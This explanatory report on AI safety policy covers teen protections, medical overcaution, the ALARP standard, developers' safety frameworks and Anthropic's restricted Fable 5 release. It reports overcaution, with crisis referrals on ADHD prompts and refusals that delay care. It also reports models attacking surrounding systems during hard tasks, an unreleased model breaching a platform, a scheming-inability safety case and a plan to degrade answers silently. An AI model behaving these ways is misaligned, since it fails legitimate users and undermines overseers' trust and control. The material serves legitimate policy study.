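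The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT in September 2026 and published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote as young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged their age.

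Seven days on new accounts is a hard test for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, so the result does not measure how often ChatGPT misses real teenagers. But a user's plain statement of their age is better evidence than the time of day they log in. A system that takes no action when a user says they are 13 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of caution in uncertain cases.

### What changed with separate rules for teenagers

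OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It runs on the same models but adds settings, instructions and filters for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when the child can't use ChatGPT, and they receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI's system cards have also begun to include tests of how its models treat under-18s.

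The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same tests on teenage ChatGPT accounts before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that responses to 201 of the mental health prompts should include a crisis resource. The table shows the share of responses to those prompts that named a crisis hotline.

| Topic | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
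| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

The share of responses that offered any resource at all, including a doctor, fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. If the institute had published only that average, readers would not have seen that hotlines nearly disappeared from answers about depression, or that results for substance use improved.

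ChatGPT refused all requests for romantic or sexual role play, reviewers found many of its crisis responses clinically sound, and the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. But while nearly all its responses to the crisis prompts had included a follow-up question before the launch, only 13% did afterwards. An adult would ask such questions, for example whether someone has already taken pills, to find out whether to call an ambulance.

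ChatGPT was also sometimes too cautious. It offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists judged that none of the prompts called for them. The institute worries that teenagers who see such referrals too often will stop reading them.

Parents would probably be most surprised by how often the alerts failed to arrive. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour, but no parent account received an alert. During weeks of other tests, the institute received four alerts. OpenAI responded that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay cannot explain all the missing alerts.

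The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep them off ChatGPT. Its before-and-after figures are less conclusive than they look, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds and the institute did not measure how far its reviewers agreed. The institute also takes money from makers of some of the products it assesses, though it says they have no influence over the results. These problems make it harder to tell whether the teenage rules made things worse, but they are much less of a reason to excuse a response to a depressed 13-year-old that mentions no hotline.

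The demand to keep teenagers off ChatGPT is harder to assess. In a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, more than half of the children who used AI had asked it about their health or body, and over a third had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. If they were barred from ChatGPT, some would take those questions to a parent or doctor. Others would register as adults, and the institute's own tests suggest they would then get no teenage protections.

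### When caution harms the patient

When clinicians use a model, excessive caution can put their patients at risk, rather than the users themselves. If a hospital nurse asks how to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys, an answer that says only to consult a doctor could delay treatment.

To examine this kind of harm, Wu and colleagues gave 31 language models 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and had experts judge how harmful each possible recommendation would be (*First, Do NOHARM*, 2025). The worst models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in about 22% of cases. About three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. A model may omit a test because it does not recognise the need for one, rather than because it is refusing to help. A safety score that counts only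 dangerous statements would miss both omissions and refusals.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, grades models on 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 physicians. Part of it tests whether a model detects when the user is a health professional and adjusts its answer. A model usually has to infer this from the user's wording. Someone who asks about "renal dosing" in milligrams per kilogram probably works in health care, but a well-read patient can use the same terms, and a nurse may use everyday language.

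A developer can check credentials, as some do for security and biology work, and give clinicians a separate version. This helps hospital staff whose employer has bought that version, but does little for a rural health worker who uses the free app on a phone and may have no specialist to ask.

### Speakers of languages with little training data

That health worker may also get worse answers because of the language they use. Developers have far more text to train on in English or French than in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria. In tests OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, its reasoning model answered about 81% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge exam in Yoruba, compared with roughly 90% in French, Arabic and Hindi, which means it made nearly twice as many mistakes in Yoruba.

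Safeguards also vary by language. Government AI institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested two models with public weights in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Their paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reports that the strength of the safeguards differed by language and type of harm. It also reports differences in how reliable AI graders were compared with human reviewers. A developer that relies on an AI grader could therefore miss a bad answer because the grader passes it.

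If a model performs poorly in the language of a person in distress, it may miss an indirect reference to suicide, or recognise the danger but recommend a hotline in another country. OpenAI consulted clinicians who had practised in 60 countries for its work on distress, but it did not break down its estimates or improvements by language. A 65% overall reduction in bad responses could include no improvement for Yoruba speakers, because they send such a small share of the messages.

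Switching to English does not fully solve the problem. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain wording to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. Four models became about 7% to 9% more likely to advise the patient to manage the condition at home. People who write in their second or third language may make more of these errors, so they could receive worse advice for the same symptoms.

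### Three policies and a question about doses

A developer can respond to these differences by building for the most vulnerable user or the typical adult, or by sorting users into groups with their own rules. These approaches differ, for example, when an adult asks a general chatbot how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, a person can safely take in a day, and gives no reason.

Most people who ask this are in pain or caring for someone who is, but a few may be thinking about an overdose. Suppose that 1,500 people in a group of a million adults show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI's estimate would suggest, and that 20% of them ask, compared with 1% of everyone else. The chatbot would then get the question from 300 people at risk and about 10,000 others. Even with the people at risk 20 times as likely to ask, about 97% of those who ask would not be planning to harm themselves.

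**Building for the most vulnerable** means that the chatbot withholds the figure and suggests a pharmacist and a crisis line. This may prompt some of the 300 to seek help, though it keeps little from them, since the limit is printed on the packet. The policy leaves the other 10,000 worse off. Someone with toothache at two in the morning may guess and take another dose, without realising that the cold remedy they took earlier also contains paracetamol. Such accidental overdoses can damage the liver, so withholding the figure can cause some of the harm the policy is meant to prevent.

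**Building for the typical adult** means that the chatbot gives the limit on the label and warns about other products that contain the drug. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position on erotic content when he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Critics replied that the company could not reliably keep minors out. Jenny Kim, a lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), accused it of "using people like guinea pigs". For the painkiller question, this policy serves nearly everyone well but offers nothing to the 300. It would also fail badly if the user next asked how much would be fatal and the chatbot still answered as if the user were a typical adult.

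One policy is to sort users, but age prediction does not help here because the person is an adult. A verified nurse could get a fuller answer, but most people who ask are not nurses. The message contains no sign of distress to sort by. The developer could search the user's earlier conversations and might find that the person wrote last week about feeling hopeless. That would identify some of the 300, but it would mean examining everyone's past conversations for signs of mental illness whenever they ask about a common medicine. The developer would still have to choose one of the other two policies as the default for everyone it could not sort.

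A well-designed answer to this question makes it mostly unnecessary to sort users. The chatbot can give the limit, explain that too much can damage the liver before a person feels ill, and say that anyone who has taken more should get emergency help at once. This adds one sentence for the person with toothache, and it warns someone who has already taken too much that they may be in danger even if they feel well. If the user then asks for a fatal amount, the chatbot should withhold it and ask whether they are all right.

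Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, advises the model to consider everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. It also gives the model more latitude to discuss maximum doses when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor. Choosing one response for everyone doesn't work when groups need incompatible answers. For example, a toxicologist treating an overdose may need the same figure that the chatbot should withhold from someone planning one. Sorting users into groups is worth the drawbacks mainly in such cases, and for products such as erotic role play that adults may use but children should not.

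### Privacy, autonomy and protection

Sorting users by age affects even the adults it is not meant to protect, because OpenAI has to infer age from every user's habits to find teenagers. An adult who objects can verify their age, after which OpenAI stops making predictions about the account, but verification requires disclosing other personal information. The seven-day deletion rule limits the damage from a leak at Persona, but it does not help an adult who has no ID and looks young.

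Ambrose argues against making such checks compulsory in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states and thinks many copy measures that failed on social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose instead proposes parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a legal duty of care, arguing that voluntary commitments have not protected children.

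Parental controls also concern more people than the company and the parent. The Youth AI Safety Institute invented a 14-year-old called Amara for its tests, who lives with an abusive father and tells ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure. It would be one for many families, but alerting this father could put Amara in more danger. If a system can notify only the linked parent, neither sending nor withholding the alert is a good option, whereas a crisis line or a school counsellor might be able to help.

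The case for overriding a user's wishes is strongest when the user is a child or when a life is in immediate danger. It is much weaker for an adult who shows signs of mania or relies heavily on a chatbot, because most adults with a mental illness can make their own decisions and have good reason to fear a company that labels them. Systems that detect these risks are also wrong too often to justify lasting consequences. If a system mistakenly treats a novelist as suicidal for one conversation, the novelist is shown a crisis line number they don't need. But if it attaches that judgment to the account, the novelist may get guarded answers for months without knowing why. Developers can reduce this harm by letting a sign of distress affect only the current conversation, and by telling users when a longer restriction applies and how to challenge it.

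## Standards for judging a release safe enough

A developer can use a risk profile to estimate how much harm a release may cause, but also needs a standard for deciding how much harm is too much. Engineers, psychologists and judges were debating such standards decades before anyone released a language model.

### How much risk people accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr inferred how much risk is acceptable from the risks people already tolerated. Starr assumed that society had found an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, and compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money value of each activity. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. Accepted risk also rose with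 roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity worth twice as much.

People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly what level of risk was acceptable. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought current risks were too high, and they saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit. They would accept more risk for more benefit, but how much more also depended on factors such as how new and how dreaded the risk was.

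Both methods are hard to apply to frontier models. Starr's needs decades of accident statistics. Use of a chatbot by a billion people also does not show that everyone at risk accepts the risk, because a company whose network is attacked with the help of a model may never have used it. Surveys can include people who do not use the model, but respondents would be judging a technology that changes every few months.

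The test in British safety law is instead what more could be done to reduce a risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained what it means to reduce risk as far as "reasonably practicable". An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

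Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines limits with the ALARP rule, which requires risks to be kept as low as reasonably practicable. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, is normally intolerable. A yearly risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. ALARP matters most between those levels.

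### Four standards and one release

Developers can use four standards to judge whether a release is safe enough. A fixed ceiling sets the most risk a developer will accept, however useful the model is and whatever rivals do. A marginal-risk standard counts only the risk a release adds beyond that from other available models and tools. A developer can also weigh benefits against harms and release the model if the benefits are greater. Under the ALARP standard ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the developer must add every safeguard unless the expense and effort would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

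Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented coding model, wants to offer it to the public. The figures here are also invented. Criminals would use Larch in 60 serious break-ins a year, but would have carried out 40 of them anyway with other tools, so the release adds 20. Each break-in costs its victim $5 million, so the added harm is $100 million a year. Customers would gain $400 million a year compared with using other models. The developer could also spend $40 million a year on a monitoring system that would prevent six of the added break-ins and save the victims $30 million.

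| Standard | Test | Result for Larch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Criminals use Larch in no more than 100 break-ins a year | 60 | Release |
| Marginal risk | The release adds no more than 10 break-ins a year | 20 | Do not release |
| Benefits against harms | Benefits exceed added harm | $400 million against $100 million | Release |
| ALARP | No practicable safeguard is missing | Monitoring is missing | Add monitoring, then release |

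An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject the monitoring system, which would cost $40 million and save $30 million. ALARP would probably require it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Even with monitoring, Larch would not meet the marginal-risk standard, because it would still add 14 break-ins.

The verdicts also depend on where the developer sets the limits. If the developer allowed 25 added break-ins instead of 10, Larch would pass the marginal test. A developer that picks its standard after seeing the results can therefore justify almost any decision. Ziosi and colleagues describe how, in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses the risks.

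### What the developers' own frameworks require

**Meta** comes closest to setting a fixed limit on risk. It will deploy a model rated "high" or "critical" only once safeguards have reduced the risk to that of a model rated "moderate or lower". It defines these ratings mostly in words but gives some numerical examples. For most cyber risks, a model does not exceed "moderate or lower" if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each. If a model does better, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and does not deploy it until it has undergone harder tests.

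For biological weapons, Meta's example criteria require a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the prompts in SecureBio's test, and at least 40% when testers use typical attack methods. Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98.0% of the hazardous prompts, well above the 80% minimum. Meta says it may raise the minimums for more capable models or riskier deployments.

When Meta revised its framework in April 2026, it made the ratings easier to trigger but relaxed what they require. A model now counts as "high" if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whereas the main test used to be whether it would "uniquely enable" one. The instruction for "high" changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the one for "critical" from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", so Meta now has a way to proceed with a model at either rating.

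**OpenAI** has a similar rule with a vaguer limit. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, the company won't deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. Models at the Critical level also need safeguards during development.

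OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first time the company rated a model Critical. Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol did so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release, with Astra's most advanced cyber abilities restricted at first.

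These results show that Astra behaved better than Sol, but they don't show that the remaining risk was low enough. Astra is also more capable, so each failure could do more damage. The 91.5% covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI has further protections around the model. However, the company does not publish the maximum failure rate it would accept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

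OpenAI may soon replace the rule. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, promised to develop the framework further after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would take about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. An ALARP assessment would need estimates like this one of the resources a safeguard requires.

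Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed limit on risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

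The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It requires the company to publish a report every three to six months on the risk that remains from its models and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy also describes measures that would keep catastrophic risk low if the whole industry adopted them, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt them alone. The company may argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision relies heavily on this argument, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

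One promise in the policy resembles ALARP. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so. But it won't necessarily delay a release in the meantime.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, but a promise to pause is of little use if the company can withdraw it when it gets close to having to pause.

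**Google** uses several standards. If a model reaches none of the dangerous capability levels in its framework, Google considers the risk acceptable. If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google must judge that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what has gone wrong before, and what other public models can do. For example, Google says its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. When deciding how to secure the weights, Google may also conclude that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

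Google adds that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". ALARP also balances the two but deliberately favours safety, which Google's rule does not. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes some of the latest changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

| Developer | Current version | Closest standard |
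|---|---|---|
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Fixed ceiling, defined mostly in words |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025, under revision | Fixed ceiling at an unstated level |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Benefits against harms, sometimes with marginal risk |
| Google | Version 3.1, April 2026 | A mixture, including marginal risk |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign must decide in advance how they will judge each systemic risk (roughly, a severe risk on a large scale). They must define levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and leave a safety margin in case their tests or safeguards prove weaker than expected. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, such as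 adding safeguards or withholding the model.

The Code thus requires something like a fixed ceiling but lets each developer propose how high it should be. This gives the EU's AI Office written criteria to question, though a company can still write lenient ones. California's SB 53 has a similar problem. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

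### Safety cases

A safety case gives outsiders a way to check a developer's claim that a release meets its standard. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated context. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model cannot help a beginner build a biological weapon through our app". The developer breaks this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists anything that might defeat the argument. The context matters because the claim could be false for a version without the app's protections.

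Safety cases for AI usually take one of three approaches. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Google DeepMind took the first approach in a published case about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, roughly as follows:

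1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and an understanding of its own situation.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of both.
3. So it could not cause severe harm in this way.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's safety case and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but they could not tell which decision the case supported. Google DeepMind might have relied on it when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5, or written it only as exploratory research.

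Researchers can publish a promising argument with gaps in its evidence, but a company should close those gaps before relying on the argument to release a model. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case either. It had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a definition, the company has to state which one it is using. They used their own, which covered losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

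The reviewers also cited two accidents against the first premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. The Knight Capital losses fall below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The comparison is imperfect because both were unintentional, but a model with harmful goals might also need to get only one bad change past ordinary checks.

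The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so the company may have had answers that it did not publish. But a safety case that outsiders cannot assess without private explanations does little to reassure them. Google's current framework requires a safety case for models that reach its critical capability levels, so a clear account of the decision, the system and the harm would now have practical value.

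### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from safety practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Most also scored close to zero on plans to look for unknown risks. But a company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would have reached 54%, which suggests that the low scores are not simply due to AI being new. The gap between the median score and the score possible with the best existing practices was widest in governance, at 20% compared with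 75%.

These scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company with good safety practices could score badly because its framework is vague, and one with poor practices could score well. The criteria also build on a proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment, so companies that take a different approach to risk may score badly. Still, Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check any they doubt. The assessment predates the 2026 versions of the Meta, Anthropic and Google frameworks.

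The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers companies' practices as well as their promises. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered its survey. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

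| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The small gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud probably means nothing, but differences in weighting alone can't explain the larger gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

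Anthropic led the first ranking, then gave up its promise to pause, and still led the second. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. A ranking can't show whether the whole industry is lowering its standards, because it only compares companies with one another.

### Does a rival's release lower the bar?

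The companies that cite competitors are relying on an argument that could excuse almost any release if it were sound:

1. What matters is the total risk to society, whichever company's model it comes from.
2. A rival has released, or soon will release, an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.
3. Anyone who wants to do harm can use the rival's model instead.
4. If a careful developer holds back, it therefore prevents little harm, and society loses the benefits of its model and its influence on safety.
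5. So the careful developer may release its model at a level of risk it would otherwise reject.

Anthropic made a version of this argument when it rewrote its policy, warning that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The first premise is reasonable, but it undermines the conclusion when every developer uses the argument. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each accepts adding up to 10 break-ins a year to the number already occurring. All ten can pass this test and together add 100 break-ins a year. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. Meta's "net new" criterion partly avoids the problem because its baseline is a world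 without general-purpose AI, which does not change when a rival releases a model.

The second premise requires knowledge about competitors that developers often lack. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. The words "soon will" are especially risky because two companies that each expect the other to release a dangerous model may both lower their standards, which would make both expectations seem correct.

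The third premise works best for misuse after a rival has published its model's weights, since no one can take those back. It works less well if the rival's model is hosted, more expensive or worse at the dangerous task. A criminal who can't use one model may switch to another, but the premise fails for harm that a model causes by itself, because a second model that might escape human control adds to the danger from the first. Google's framework seems to reflect this difference, since it lists the capabilities of other public models among the factors in its deployment rule for misuse, but not in its deployment rules for models that could speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions.

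A rival's release reduces a model's benefits as well as its added harm, which the fourth premise leaves out. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model as capable as Larch. Criminals could now carry out 55 of the 60 break-ins without Larch, so releasing it would add only five, which would cause $25 million in harm. Larch would now pass the marginal-risk test. But most customers could use the rival's model too, so the gain from Larch might fall from $400 million to $20 million. Larch would then fail the comparison of benefits and harms, which it passed before.

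A developer can be careful about what it releases without leaving the field. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development for several weeks and still expected to release the model soon. A year's delay might set a developer back much more, and this case is little evidence of how much. Developers could avoid some of that setback by slowing down together. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, but only if other leading developers stopped too, and neither had committed to stopping first.

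The argument therefore holds only when criminals already have free and permanent access to an equally capable model. A developer may then have good reason to drop a safeguard that no longer prevents any misuse. A forecast that a rival will provide such access is not enough, and the argument does not justify relaxing safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour.

OpenAI's policy is close to this narrower position. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions would prevent much of the gradual slide if OpenAI applied them strictly,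 but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic makes firmer promises in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its serious competitors can make such a case, it will at least match their precautions, and delay until it does. It makes no such promise for when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to lower its standards would be greatest, although it says it would strongly consider pausing.

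### Who bears the risk, who gains and who decides

In the Larch example, customers gain $400 million, while victims of the added break-ins lose $100 million. Some victims may also be customers, but others will never have used Larch. The developer could in principle compensate all the victims and leave everyone better off. Unless it does, approving the release because its benefits exceed its harms means accepting the victims' losses for the sake of other people's gains.

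Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks applies here. A programmer who lets Larch edit files has chosen a risk and can keep backups, but a hospital that a criminal attacks with Larch never chose the risk. If the public wants imposed risks to be even ten times lower than chosen ones, let alone 1,000 times lower, a developer shouldn't apply the same limit to both. None of the four developers' rules for severe risks sets a separate limit for risks to people who never agreed to use the model.

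The people who decide whether a release is safe enough usually work for the company that will earn money from it. At Meta, the same officers judge the danger before and after safeguards. The AI Safety Index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed no points for internal audit.

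Developers have the best access to the evidence about whether a release is safe. The threat of losing customers and facing lawsuits gives them a reason to avoid a bad release, but this pressure is weakest for the worst risks because a company can't lose more than it owns. A disaster that costs society a hundred times the company's value would cost its shareholders no more than an ordinary bankruptcy, and they would still receive their full share of the profits if the disaster never happened.

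Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough, but under its own policy outside reviewers cannot block a release. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report when the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days and lets them disagree openly.

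## Opening a model to everyone while blocking some tasks

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone but blocked the tasks it considered too risky. The same day it gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer blocks, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products describes them as configurations of one model with the same weights.

The model was the most capable Anthropic had trained. In one test without safeguards, it turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control of software) in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, until then the strongest model Anthropic offered to the public, succeeded in 8.8%. The test left out some of Firefox's normal defences, so real attacks would be harder.

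Anthropic restricted Fable 5 in four areas.

| Area | What Anthropic blocked at launch | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive tasks, and tasks that serve attackers and defenders alike | The model could make attacks easier and cheaper |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests | The model could give weapons makers help they could not find elsewhere |
| Distillation | Attempts to collect answers for training a competing model | Others could release similar abilities without safeguards |
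| Frontier AI development | Work such as building large-scale training systems or designing AI chips | The model could speed up developers with weaker safeguards |

Safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers, flag anything that seems to fall in these areas. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, at first Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Companies that use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal with a reason by default, but can switch on the fallback.

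At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average could include accountants who never see a fallback and biology students who see one almost every time. If biology made up 3% of sessions and all of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

A fallback is useful only if the weaker model can help honest users without being capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its safeguards performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than a model they could already use.

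### The limit users could not see

Anthropic did not originally plan to tell users when the limit on AI development applied. Fable 5 would have given them worse answers without notice. The company disclosed this plan on page 13 of the system card, and the plan caused an immediate outcry, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile".

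By the evening after the launch, Anthropic had agreed to use a visible fallback instead. It told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced. With a visible fallback, a researcher comparing models knows which results to discard and an engineer can take the problem to another model, whereas both might trust a bad answer if the limit were hidden.

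Some critics wanted Anthropic to drop the limit. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compared the limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications. The limit also protects Anthropic's business, so it needs stronger evidence than the block on biological weapons does, even if Anthropic's worry about developers with weaker safeguards is sincere. Anthropic itself says it is uncertain how severe the risk is.

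### From a written rule to a working block

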